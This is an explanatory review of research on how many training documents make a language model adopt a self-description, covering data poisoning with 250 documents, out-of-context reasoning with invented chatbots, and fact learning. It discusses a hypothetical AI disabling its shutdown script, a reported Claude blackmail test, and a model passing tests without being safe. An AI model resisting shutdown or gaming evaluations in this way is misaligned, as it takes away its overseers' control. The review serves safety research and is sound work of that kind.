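# How few training documents make a language model adopt a description of itself

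## What it means for a model to adopt a description of itself

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous collection of writing, some of it about AI, including news reports, research papers, product pages, and novels about machines that turn on their makers. A model can pick up a description of AI systems from this text and later behave accordingly, without ever having been shown an example of the behaviour. Researchers have produced this effect on purpose since 2023, but it is much less clear how many documents it takes. The number matters to anyone who hopes to keep a trait out of a model by excluding descriptions of it from the training data.

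Suppose a developer assembles 300 million documents and removes nearly all of the ones about AI, but misses three hundred pages that describe AI systems as resisting when people try to switch them off. The developer trains a model on the collection, turns it into an assistant and deploys it. An operator then tells the assistant that it will go offline at six o'clock.

The three hundred pages can make a difference at that moment only if training left some trace of them in the model. The model must also connect the "AI systems" in those pages with whatever is now answering the operator, and that connection must be strong enough to change its answer or actions despite the later training that taught it to be helpful.

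### From a corpus to an assistant

The corpus is the whole collection of training text, and a document is one item in it, such as a web page, an article or a file of code. Software splits each document into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. A thousand tokens of English is roughly 750 words. Developers measure a corpus in tokens because documents differ so much in length.

In pretraining, the longest stage of training, a model learns to predict how a document continues from its beginning. The result is a base model, which can continue any text plausibly but has no settled role. To continue a story or a forum quarrel well, it has to keep track of who is speaking and what that person would say. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) liken the base model to an author with a large cast of characters, which they call personas.

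Many developers add midtraining after pretraining, a shorter stage on selected documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens of longer and better material. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Post-training is the last stage, in which developers turn the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations and by rewarding or preferring some answers over others. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations, then 270,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

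According to Marks and his co-authors at the AI company Anthropic, post-training refines one of the characters a model can write, "the Assistant", rather than replacing the whole cast, and the model goes on predicting what that character would write. Early in post-training the model learns that the Assistant is an AI, and from then on anything in the corpus about how AIs behave is evidence about the character. They show this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They began the model's private reasoning with a line about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. The opening line invited the model to name a secret goal, and nobody traced the answer to particular documents. Still, Marks and his colleagues find it very hard to believe that post-training rewarded that goal, and the corpus is the obvious source.

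### Three levels of adoption

A self-description is a text that describes what an AI system is or how it behaves, and that a model could apply to itself. A model adopts a self-description when having it in the training data changes what the model says about itself or does. Adoption has three levels.

- Recall: the model can repeat the description. Asked what AI systems do when someone tries to switch them off, the model in the invented case answers that they resist.
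- Self-attribution: the model presents the description as true of itself. Asked whether it would resist, it answers yes.
- Behaviour: the model acts as described. It receives the notice about six o'clock, has access to the server, and disables the shutdown script.

Recall is the easiest of these. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models on descriptions of made-up chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They then tested whether the models could state the description and whether they would answer in German when prompted as Pangolin. Given enough data, even the smallest models learned to state the description. Acting on it was harder, and the small models improved less at that.

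A model can recite a description of itself without acting on it, because acting also requires linking the description to itself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He now knows the fact, but he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model can hold a lot of information about AI systems without any of it affecting its own output.

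Commercial models can also know a description without fully adopting it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude models on documents about the character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Afterwards the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", a sign that they had not fully applied the description to themselves. But the models that recalled the documents' facts better also tended to behave better in a test that tempted them to blackmail someone. Recall and behavior can therefore improve together, at least when the training documents are many and detailed and some ordinary chat training follows.

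*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) gives a reason not to measure adoption by asking the model about itself. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models gave in to pushback, misused tools or lied under pressure, in nine sets of tests, and had each model predict its own rates. Agreement between the predictions and the behaviour was 0.04, on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models also understated their harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. The study mostly used ordinary models and planted no descriptions in them, so its result concerns self-reports rather than adoption itself, but it means that a model may deny a trait it shows or claim one it lacks.

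*The Quine Test* (2026) approached the question from the other direction, testing whether a second model could use a model's account of itself to make the same choices on 110 items. The second model's choices came reliably closer to the first's only when the account listed the preferences one by one or stated them as a policy. The second model read the account in its prompt, not in its training data, so the result is only a loose guide to training. If it carries over, developers should worry more about three hundred pages that spell out what an AI does at shutdown than about the same amount of reflection on machine nature.

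Some published results do not fit a single level of adoption. Tice and colleagues gave their models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, and counted how often the models picked the harmful one. Answering "which approach do you implement?" is more than reciting a description but less than carrying out the chosen action, and the paper describes its scores as measuring propensity, not execution. A claim that "three hundred documents are enough" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the level, because the same documents might be plenty for recall but far too few to change how the model acts.

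### Count and share

There are two ways to state how much of something a corpus contains. The count is the number of documents of that kind. The share is the fraction of all training tokens that those documents make up. One follows from the other:

share = number of documents × mean tokens per document ÷ tokens in the corpus

If the leftover pages average 1,000 tokens, 300 of them contain 300,000 tokens. That is 0.01% of a corpus of 3 billion tokens. The invented corpus has 300 million documents, which at the same average length total 300 billion tokens, so the same 300 pages make up only 0.0001% of it.

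Two studies in this field used very different numbers of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added a few hundred corrupted documents to pretraining to test whether they could plant a hidden fault. Tice and colleagues added millions of machine-written documents about AI.

| Case | Documents | Tokens per document | Tokens in the corpus | Share |
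|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case, small corpus | 300 | 1,000 | 3 billion | 0.01% |
| Invented case, large corpus | 300 | 1,000 | 300 billion | 0.0001% |
| Souly and colleagues, smallest model | 250 | 1,680 | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 250 | 1,680 | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| Tice and colleagues, pretraining | about 6.8 million | about 740 | 500 billion | about 1% |

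Documents vary in length, so a document count is only a rough measure of the amount of training text. The documents in the table average 740 tokens in one study and 1,680 in the other, and a set of stories Kutasov and colleagues used works out to about 2,500 each. Three hundred documents could therefore contain anywhere from about 220,000 to 750,000 tokens.

The added documents' share of the training text also depends on which text is counted, so a percentage is ambiguous unless the training stage is named. In one variant of their experiment, Tice and colleagues added the documents only from midtraining onward. The documents came to roughly 500 million tokens, which was 1% of the midtraining text but 0.09% of all the text the model had been trained on by then. In another variant, they put the same documents into a short extra stage at the end of training, where they made up half of the text.

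In the invented case, the developer's clean-up removed the sober articles about AI along with the alarming ones, so the three hundred pages may be one millionth of the corpus and yet most of what the model reads about AI and off switches. We can't tell from the conversion whether what matters is the pages' share of all text or their share of text on the subject.

Neither the number of documents nor their share of the training data measures how varied they are. Three hundred copies of one sentence and three hundred rewordings of it have the same count and nearly the same share, but in the Pangolin experiments the model learned to act on the description only from the rewordings.

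### Why restrict a corpus at all

A model that proves theorems or predicts the shapes of molecules has little use for essays about people or about AI, and some safety researchers see an advantage in leaving them out. Kumar and Garrabrant made the general case in a post, *Thoughts on Human Models*. Much safety research has an AI system learn what people value by building a model of them. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant wanted the field to prioritise "approaches that work well in the absence of human models". A system that has learned little about people is far from being able to manipulate them. The drawback is that keeping it that way makes its reasoning harder to supervise, because close supervision gives a system many chances to learn about its supervisors. Supervising the system closely might matter more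 than keeping it ignorant of people.

There are at least two arguments for removing text about AI from training data. Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model which learns to predict essays about powerful models with bad goals becomes more likely to take on bad goals. A more practical worry is that the training data also includes papers on how developers test and monitor their models, which a model could use to recognise a test and pass it without being safe.

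People dispute how seriously to take Turner's argument, and he himself called the problem still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Anthropic has since made a stronger claim about its Claude 4 models, which in 2025 threatened to expose an engineer's affair in a fictional office scenario to avoid being shut down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* quotes the company as believing that the behaviour came from internet text about evil, self-preserving AI. Kutasov and colleagues found indirect support for this. Misbehaviour was more frequent when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and it fell after training on stories about well-behaved AIs. Neither finding comes from removing the suspect text and training again, which Tice and colleagues did with a much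 smaller model. That model chose the harmful option less often.

Developers have reasons to clean a corpus, but no filter removes everything. They need to know whether the residual, the unwanted text that gets past the filter, is small enough.

### Drowned, or enough?

Research on deliberate tampering long assumed that the effect of a set of documents depends on its share of the training data. Three hundred pages would then have little effect, because each nudges the model once while hundreds of millions of other documents nudge it elsewhere. A corpus a hundred times larger would need a hundred times as many pages for the same effect. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attacker controls 0.1% of the training data, which for the largest model in the table would mean some 155,000 documents of the length they used.

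The rival expectation is that a fixed number of documents is enough, whatever the size of the corpus. Larger models train on more text, but they also learn more from each example, which might cancel the effect of the extra text. Souly and colleagues found something like this for their planted fault, where 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried. But the fault was a meaningless trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and nothing else in the corpus was about that phrase. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed quantity of text would also be enough to shift how a model expects an AI to behave.

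How well a developer must filter a growing corpus depends on whether the share of troublesome pages matters or their number. Suppose a filter lets through one such page per million documents. That leaves 300 pages among 300 million documents and 3,000 among 3 billion. The filter is equally safe for both corpora if only the share matters, but if the number matters, a filter that was good enough for last year's model may not be good enough for the next, larger one.

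## How often a fact must appear before a model learns it

A model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody has measured how many times a model must see a claim about AI, such as the claim in the three hundred pages that AI systems resist shutdown, before learning it. Researchers have measured this for facts about invented people and places, which are easier to study because the model can't learn them from any other text in the corpus.

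### What one exposure does

Each training step adjusts a model's weights to make the words in one batch of text slightly more probable. The basic account of how this affects a single fact comes from *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024). The researchers resumed training partly trained versions of the open model OLMo, adding 120 new passages to the training text. GPT-4 had written these passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The model saw 40 of the passages once, another 40 ten times in identical words, and the other 40 ten times in different words. Repeats came 100 steps apart, with about 400 million tokens of ordinary text in between.

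Each time the model saw a passage, the probability it gave to the right words jumped, then fell as training continued on other text. It had not fallen all the way back by the next exposure, so the small gains added up. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. The amount of earlier training made no clear difference. The larger model gained no more from a passage after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion.

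Forgetting was fast at first and then slow. Let R be the fraction of the gain that remains, starting at 1. Between steps t₁ and t₂ after the last exposure, it changes by

ΔR ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ ÷ t₁)

where a was between 0.14 and 0.26 for the larger model. If a is 0.2, the model loses a fifth of the gain between the first step and the tenth, another fifth by the hundredth, and another by the thousandth. Extending these lines to zero, Chang and colleagues estimated that the gain would disappear after somewhere between 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens. They concluded that there is a "learnability threshold": if a fact's appearances are so far apart that the model forgets each one before the next, the gains never add up, however long training lasts.

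In the invented corpus of 300 billion tokens, three hundred evenly spread pages would appear once every billion tokens, well within that limit. Three pages would be 100 billion tokens apart, which might exceed it. But the limit was extrapolated from forgetting measured over about 6 billion tokens, and with smaller batches it fell to between 2 and 9 billion tokens. The experiment also measured probabilities rather than the model's answers, and the right answer can become much more probable without becoming the model's first choice.

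### Learning to look things up

OLMo could already retrieve facts when it was trained on text about the Martian government. A model trained from scratch has to learn this first. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a model of 44 million parameters, trained on biographies of invented people and tested on wordings it had not seen for those people. The model quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall, then stopped improving for a long time before it began to link particular people with particular facts. This plateau lasted almost proportionally longer when the data included more people, and so fewer biographies of each in a given amount of training.

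During the plateau, the model was developing the internal connections that carry information from a person's name to the point where a fact about that person is needed. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with these connections copied from a model past the plateau, the plateau disappeared. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others, so common facts can help a model develop connections that it later uses for rare ones. A large pretrained model already has these connections, so experiments that train a model from scratch probably overstate how many exposures a pretrained model would need to learn one more fact.

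### Ten exposures or a thousand

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models only on biographies of up to 20 million invented people and calculated how much information the models had stored. The models held about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. An exposure here means any statement of the fact, and the wording varied. These figures show how much repetition it takes to fill a model with facts that share its limited capacity, not the minimum needed to learn a single fact.

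Later studies have found learning at lower counts. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters answered multiple-choice questions about invented facts, and their accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off around 1,000. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) found a useful range of about 10 to 100 exposures for biographies inserted into natural text. Models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer.

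*LMEnt* (2025) followed a model with 1 billion parameters through its training and found that it still learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times, a net gain of 8%, while it forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times. The test was lenient, since one correct answer was enough for a fact to count as learned. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes recall as a curve that rises with the number of encounters, rather than setting a single critical number.

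Older estimates from real corpora suggested much slower learning, possibly because researchers counted every document that mentioned a person, even if it left out the fact. The same mistake is easy to make with a filtered corpus. Of three hundred pages left after filtering that mention AI and shutdown, perhaps only forty state that the AI resists.

### Why the wording has to vary

A model can also be trained on a fact more than a thousand times and recite it almost without error, yet still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people, each described in a six-sentence biography. They pretrained a model on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and then tested it on questions about the other half. When each person had only one biography, repeated word for word, the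 model completed the biographies almost without error but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A larger model failed in the same way after training on every biography 1,350 times.

Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in both wording and sentence order. It was 41% when only the wording varied, and 70% when the same six sentences appeared in five different orders.

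To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether they could read a person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, they could almost never do so until just before the employer's name. The model had tied the employer to the particular words before it, such as the birth date and the university. In the model trained on varied biographies, they could read the employer as soon as the person's name had appeared. When the surrounding words keep changing, the name is the only reliable cue, so the model attaches the fact to the name. A question gives the name without the rest of the biography, so the model can retrieve only facts attached to the name.

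Chang and colleagues found that identical passages produced larger gains than reworded ones, but the model also forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups were about level.

A self-description copied across three hundred pages could thus leave a model able to finish the sentence but unable to say how AI systems respond to shutdown. Still, the rest of the corpus can partly make up for a lack of variation. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, the model also got better at answering questions about the others. When they included questions and answers about half of the people in pretraining, accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6%, even with one fixed biography per person. Web text contains many varied accounts of the same facts and many questions with answers, so a model might learn to answer questions using a description that always appears in the same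 wording.

### When a fact is too rare to be worth storing

All these counts leave out how much other text the model trains on. Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2024 that when seven-eighths of the training tokens were uninformative filler, models stored twenty times less useful knowledge at 100 exposures per fact than without the filler. At 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues reported a sharper effect in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They mixed biographies of invented people into educational web text and trained models of different sizes from scratch. The wording varied between appearances, so a lack of variety cannot explain the failures. To test recall, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthplace is", and counted only exact completions as correct. The smaller model in the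 table trained on biographies of 320,000 people, and the larger one on 1.28 million.

| Parameters | Share of biographies | Training tokens | Appearances of each biography | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 20% | 32 billion | about 200 | 0.4% |
| 70 million | 30% | 32 billion | about 300 | 7.3% |
| 70 million | 45% | 32 billion | about 450 | 58.1% |
| 70 million | 20% | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |
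| 410 million | 40% | 32 billion | about 100 | about 80% |
| 410 million | 20% | 128 billion | about 200 | near zero |

The larger model learned most of the biographies when each appeared a hundred times, but almost none when each appeared two hundred times in four times as much text. Here the outcome depended on each biography's share of the training text, which was half as large in the second case.

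Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, and training that runs long enough should fill it with whatever most improves prediction. Storing a general pattern of web text helps more often than storing a fact, which helps only when that fact comes up. But each additional pattern helps less, because a larger model has already captured the most useful ones.

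The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose that the average prediction error on web text, for a model with room for M bits, is C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. One more bit of room then reduces the error by αA × M^(−α−1). A bit spent on a fact that comes up with frequency f reduces it by f. When the biographies are a small part of the mixture, the fact is worth storing only if

f > αA ÷ M^(α+1)

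Below that frequency, a model makes the best use of its capacity by storing nothing about the fact, even if all the biographies would fit. Every biography in the experiment appeared equally often, so they all crossed the threshold at about the same share of the training data, and recall rose abruptly.

The formula also predicts how the threshold changes with model size. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies that appeared at different frequencies. The threshold frequency was proportional to model size to the power of −1.15, near the predicted −1.28. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about fourteen times rarer. If its corpus is also ten times larger, the number of appearances it needs falls by about 30%. A threshold that depends on a fact's share of the corpus can therefore look like a roughly fixed count when models and corpora grow together. Souly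 and colleagues found this pattern for their planted fault.

There are reasons to be careful about applying this to ordinary text. Training was expensive, so Gu and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once. They also expect the change to be less abrupt in real corpora, where facts differ in frequency and difficulty, though the threshold would still apply to each fact separately. They found a similar relation in the released models Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, whose larger versions could answer questions about more obscure subjects. They judged obscurity by how few views a subject's Wikipedia page had, a rough substitute for how often the training data mentioned the subject.

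### When three hundred pages are enough for recall

The 410-million-parameter model learned facts that came up about once every 320 million tokens. One of the three hundred pages comes up every billion tokens. If the measured relation between model size and the frequency needed carries over, a model with a little over a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, could learn the pages' claim. This is a rough estimate, since it combines two different sets of biographies and assumes that every page states the claim.

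It also assumes that the pages all make the same claim. Three hundred pages saying that AI systems resist shutdown repeat one claim three hundred times, but if each page attributes a different habit to AI systems, each claim appears only once and a model will probably learn few of them. Gu and colleagues raised recall by discarding some of the biographies while keeping the biographies' total share of the training data fixed, so that each remaining one appeared more often.

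The position of the pages in training also matters. If they all came at the start of a run of 300 billion tokens, the forgetting formula with a at 0.2 implies that about 97% of their effect would be gone by the end. If they came near the end, their effect would have little time to fade before post-training. A small number of pages is therefore most likely to be enough for recall when a large model is trained on one claim in many wordings, either at regular intervals or late in pretraining, and least likely when a small model is trained on scattered claims, or one fixed sentence, early on.

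Nothing else in the training data contradicts a fact about an invented person, such as their birthplace. But a claim about AI, such as that it resists being shut down, may conflict with the many accounts in an ordinary corpus of software that switches off without incident. None of these experiments measured how many exposures a model needs to learn a claim that other documents contradict.

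## From a learned description to behaviour

Suppose the model has learned from the three hundred pages that AI systems resist shutdown. The operator's notice about six o'clock doesn't mention those pages or ask what AI systems do, so to act on the description, the model has to recall it without being asked to. Using facts learned in training to answer a prompt that neither contains nor directly mentions them is called out-of-context reasoning. Berglund and colleagues introduced a way to test it in 2023, using made-up chatbots such as Pangolin.

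### Seven chatbots and no examples

Each of the seven chatbots had one habit. For example, Pangolin replied in German, and Aardvark responded to the name of a country with its international calling code. The training texts described these habits but never showed them, so none of the texts contained a German reply from Pangolin.

The usual test prompt stated that Pangolin had been given the input "What's the weather like?" and ended with Pangolin's name and a colon. To pass, the model had to continue in German, which the prompt did not mention. Each chatbot got 100 such inputs. Software marked every answer right or wrong, using a language detector in Pangolin's case, and the overall score was the average across the seven chatbots. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 2% before any fine-tuning.

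In the first version of the experiment, the training set described each chatbot in a single sentence, repeated 300 times. GPT-3 scored at most 6%, and Berglund and colleagues attributed that small gain to errors in the automatic marking of one task. Training on the copies five times gave a lower score than training on them once.

For the second version, they wrote five descriptions of each chatbot by hand and had ChatGPT reword them until there were 300, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They checked that none contained an example of the habit. The score rose to 17%, but one or two easy tasks could account for most of that, because the score averages seven tasks and performing one perfectly adds 14 points.

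The score rose further, to 37%, when the training set also included three other chatbots, each with its own descriptions and 50 examples of it at work. These examples could teach the model that a chatbot's description predicts what it will do. But the examples did not help when the descriptions were all copies. Replacing a tenth of the copies with rewordings lifted the score above the untrained model's 2%. That is very few distinct descriptions, about 30 of the 300 per chatbot, but the other 270 or so were copies, and the test seems to have included the examples of other chatbots.

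Results differed widely between chatbots. The table shows them for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models, with 300 rewordings per chatbot and the examples of other chatbots.

| Chatbot | Described habit | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 60% | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 0% | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 0% | 60% |
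| Narwhal | Names the sentiment of a text | 10% | 10% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 0% | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Pangolin is the standard illustration of this experiment, but with this prompt even the largest model almost never answered in German. Quokka was the easiest chatbot to imitate, probably because its description contains the words it is supposed to say, so a model that can recite the description has nearly performed the task. To imitate Pangolin or Albatross, a model has to depart from what usually follows a question, which is an attempt at a correct answer in the same language. Resisting shutdown may require a similar departure, if a notice that a system will go offline is usually followed by an acknowledgement. The number of descriptions needed for one behaviour may therefore be a poor guide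 to the number needed for another.

### Why reciting comes before acting

To recite Pangolin's description, a model has to follow "Pangolin" with "German", a pairing that appears many times in the training texts. A model acting on the description has to retrieve the same fact without writing it down and use it to choose every word of a reply. The texts about Pangolin contain none of the German words in that reply. Berglund and colleagues looked through samples of the answers and found none in which a model had first written out the description as a reminder.

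Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, but the score for acting on them rose with model size, from 10% to 14%, 29% and 37% across the four GPT-3 models. Larger models also needed fewer descriptions, both to recite and to act. Scores rose with size on a second, automatically chosen set of tasks too.

Some of this rise comes from larger models being better at following instructions in general, not from memory. Small models also did worse when the prompt itself contained the instruction to answer in German. But every model did better with the instruction in the prompt than with the description in its training data, and the gap widened between the 6.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3. Larger models were more likely to act on what they had read in training, but they still did much worse than when told directly.

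### Two facts from two documents

The operator's assistant would have to combine two facts, that AI systems resist shutdown and that it is an AI system. Berglund and colleagues tested a task with the same structure by giving each chatbot a second description. One set of documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and another that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt then mentioned only Latent's AI assistant. With 200 documents linking the chatbot to its second description and 300 describing its behaviour, the best model, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, scored 9%. Most of the successes came from the German task, which GPT-3 models performed on most inputs with one particular prompt wording. Scores on the other tasks were close to zero.

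More capable models can have the same difficulty. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people. A model might learn that Russ is married to Hay, and separately that Hay was born in a city called Showing, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. But when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance, even though the training set included hundreds of solved examples about other couples.

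One possible explanation is that a model processes text through a fixed sequence of layers, so it has to look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If the birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than the spouse, the model finds the name "Hay" too late to use it. Balesni and colleagues forced the spouse facts into the lower layers and the birthplace facts into the higher ones, but the models still failed.

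The models could usually answer when they were allowed to write out the intermediate step, and they could answer directly when both facts had appeared in the same training document. They could also combine a newly learned fact with one from pretraining. For example, a model that learned in fine-tuning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

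The last condition is closest to the invented case. The fact that an assistant is an AI appears in a great many of its training examples, and only the claim about shutdown comes from the three hundred pages. Many current models also reason in writing before they act, which avoids the obstacle entirely. Berglund and colleagues deliberately left written reasoning out of their main tests because human overseers could read it and step in.

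Models can also combine hints from different documents. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments by Treutlein and colleagues in which models inferred an unnamed concept from many training examples, none of which was enough to identify it on its own. A filter that removes only explicit statements about AI and shutdown could therefore miss documents that together imply the same thing.

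### The reversal curse

Models are also sensitive to the order in which a sentence presents a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sets of 30 facts about invented celebrities, with each fact worded in 30 ways. Some sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", while others put the name first, such as one stating that Daphne Barrington is the director of a film.

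| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A model that had learned which film Daphne Barrington directed could not name the film's director. It gave her name no higher probability than any other name in the set. This is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" may not infer "B is A". The failure appeared at every model size tested, and increasing the training set from 3,000 to 40,000 documents did not fix it. Models easily reversed the sentence when it was in the prompt.

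The likely cause is that models learn to predict each word only from the words before it. Training on a sentence that begins with Daphne Barrington's name strengthens the model's association from her name to the film, but not from the film to her name.

The same thing happened with instructions, which are closer to behaviour. The researchers trained Llama models on rules for answering particular questions, with examples of most of the rules in use. On questions for which they had seen no example, the models followed the rule more than 80% of the time when it put the question before the answer, but less than 7% of the time, probably by chance, when it put the answer first, as in "Give this answer when you see this question".

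By the same logic, a page stating that AI systems resist being switched off is more likely to affect an assistant than one stating that resistance to shutdown is typical of AI systems. The first page names AI systems and then the behaviour, and a model that has learned that it is an AI needs the fact in that order to apply it to itself. The second might only teach the model to answer "AI systems" when asked what resists being switched off. A developer who wants to know how many harmful pages remain would have to count the ones that name AI systems first.

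The reversal curse is probably weaker when a model trains on whole pages rather than single sentences, since a writer who discusses something at length tends to state it in both orders. But Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to the fact that a few subjects get most of the mentions, so a rarely mentioned fact may never appear in the other order. Their remedy is to train on each text a second time with the word order reversed but names kept intact.

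### Conflicting sources and diluted data

All the descriptions of Pangolin agreed, which is seldom true of what people write about AI. In a separate experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two conflicting descriptions of each of 60 chatbots, one credited to TechNews and the other to BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training set also contained a description with no source, which agreed with one of the two. The model could learn from these unsourced descriptions which source was right more often. The researchers then asked it what the other 20 chatbots do.

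| How often TechNews was right | How often the model sided with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model followed the more reliable source nearly every time, even when that source was wrong about a quarter of the chatbots. But these tests only required it to state the habit. The researchers also ran tests in which it had to act on the more reliable description, and these were inconclusive. A model may therefore learn to discount three hundred alarming pages if the rest of the corpus shows that such writing is unreliable, but this experiment found the effect only in recall.

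They also tested the effect of unrelated text by keeping 300 descriptions of each chatbot and mixing in growing amounts of OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. The score fell a little when web text made up 35% of the mixture, and only modestly further by 80%. Over that range, the number of descriptions seems to have mattered more than their share of the data.

The range was narrow compared with real pretraining. If the 80% refers to documents, descriptions of any one chatbot still made up about one document in fifty. In the invented corpus, the three hundred pages make up one document in a million. The experiment shows that descriptions don't have to dominate a training set to affect behaviour, but not whether they would still affect it at a share twenty thousand times smaller.

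Berglund and colleagues call their setting a toy one, partly because the training sets were small and artificial, and partly because they fine-tuned existing models instead of including the descriptions in pretraining. They could not say in which direction this biased the results. In a larger and more varied corpus, retrieving the right description might be harder, or it might be easier because the model would have a fuller picture of the world to fit it into. GPT-3 could also already write German and give calling codes, so it only had to learn from the descriptions when to do so. Learning an unfamiliar skill from a description would be a harder test. Any model trained on fiction is familiar with refusing or stalling, but disabling a particular shutdown script also takes technical skill.

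### How descriptions affect later training

A description that hardly changes a model's behaviour at first can still affect what it learns next. Berglund and colleagues showed this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more frequent. They asked LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence film review. The scoring rule was

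reward = positive tone of the review (from 0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

Nothing in the prompt suggested German. One group of models had been fine-tuned on data that included the 300 descriptions of Pangolin. A control group had the same training without them, so the two groups' fine-tuning data differed by less than 10%. After 500 training steps, the first group answered in German 88% of the time and had an average reward of 9.16. The control group learned to write increasingly positive reviews, but its average reward levelled off at about 0.95 because it never learned that answers in German were rewarded.

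Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes gives. The descriptions presumably made German replies likely enough that the model occasionally produced one, and the reward then made them more frequent. The starting tendency may have been tiny. In the same experiment, another chatbot, which the training texts described as speaking Spanish but never showed doing so, answered in Spanish 0.01% of the time before reinforcement learning began. A test of a few hundred prompts would almost certainly have missed this. If a few pages about shutdown had left a similarly small tendency, post-training could strengthen it, provided that the developer's scoring rule happened to favour a model that keeps itself running.

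Descriptions also made training by example faster in a newer model. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots, including one called Axolotl that prefers words beginning with a vowel. They then trained it in seven rounds, each on 50 replies with a higher proportion of such words than the round before. Vowel-initial words made up half of its output after four rounds, while a copy of GPT-4o not trained on the descriptions of Axolotl needed all seven. The descriptions did not help the smaller GPT-4o mini.

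The same researchers tested whether a model could recognise a chatbot from its habits. After training on the descriptions, GPT-4o gave its own name as Pangolin in 49% of answers, and in at least 84% when the conversation already contained one or more German replies. But GPT-4o did not recognise the other two chatbots from their replies, and GPT-4o mini recognised none of the three. The 300 descriptions were therefore enough for only one of the six combinations of model and chatbot.

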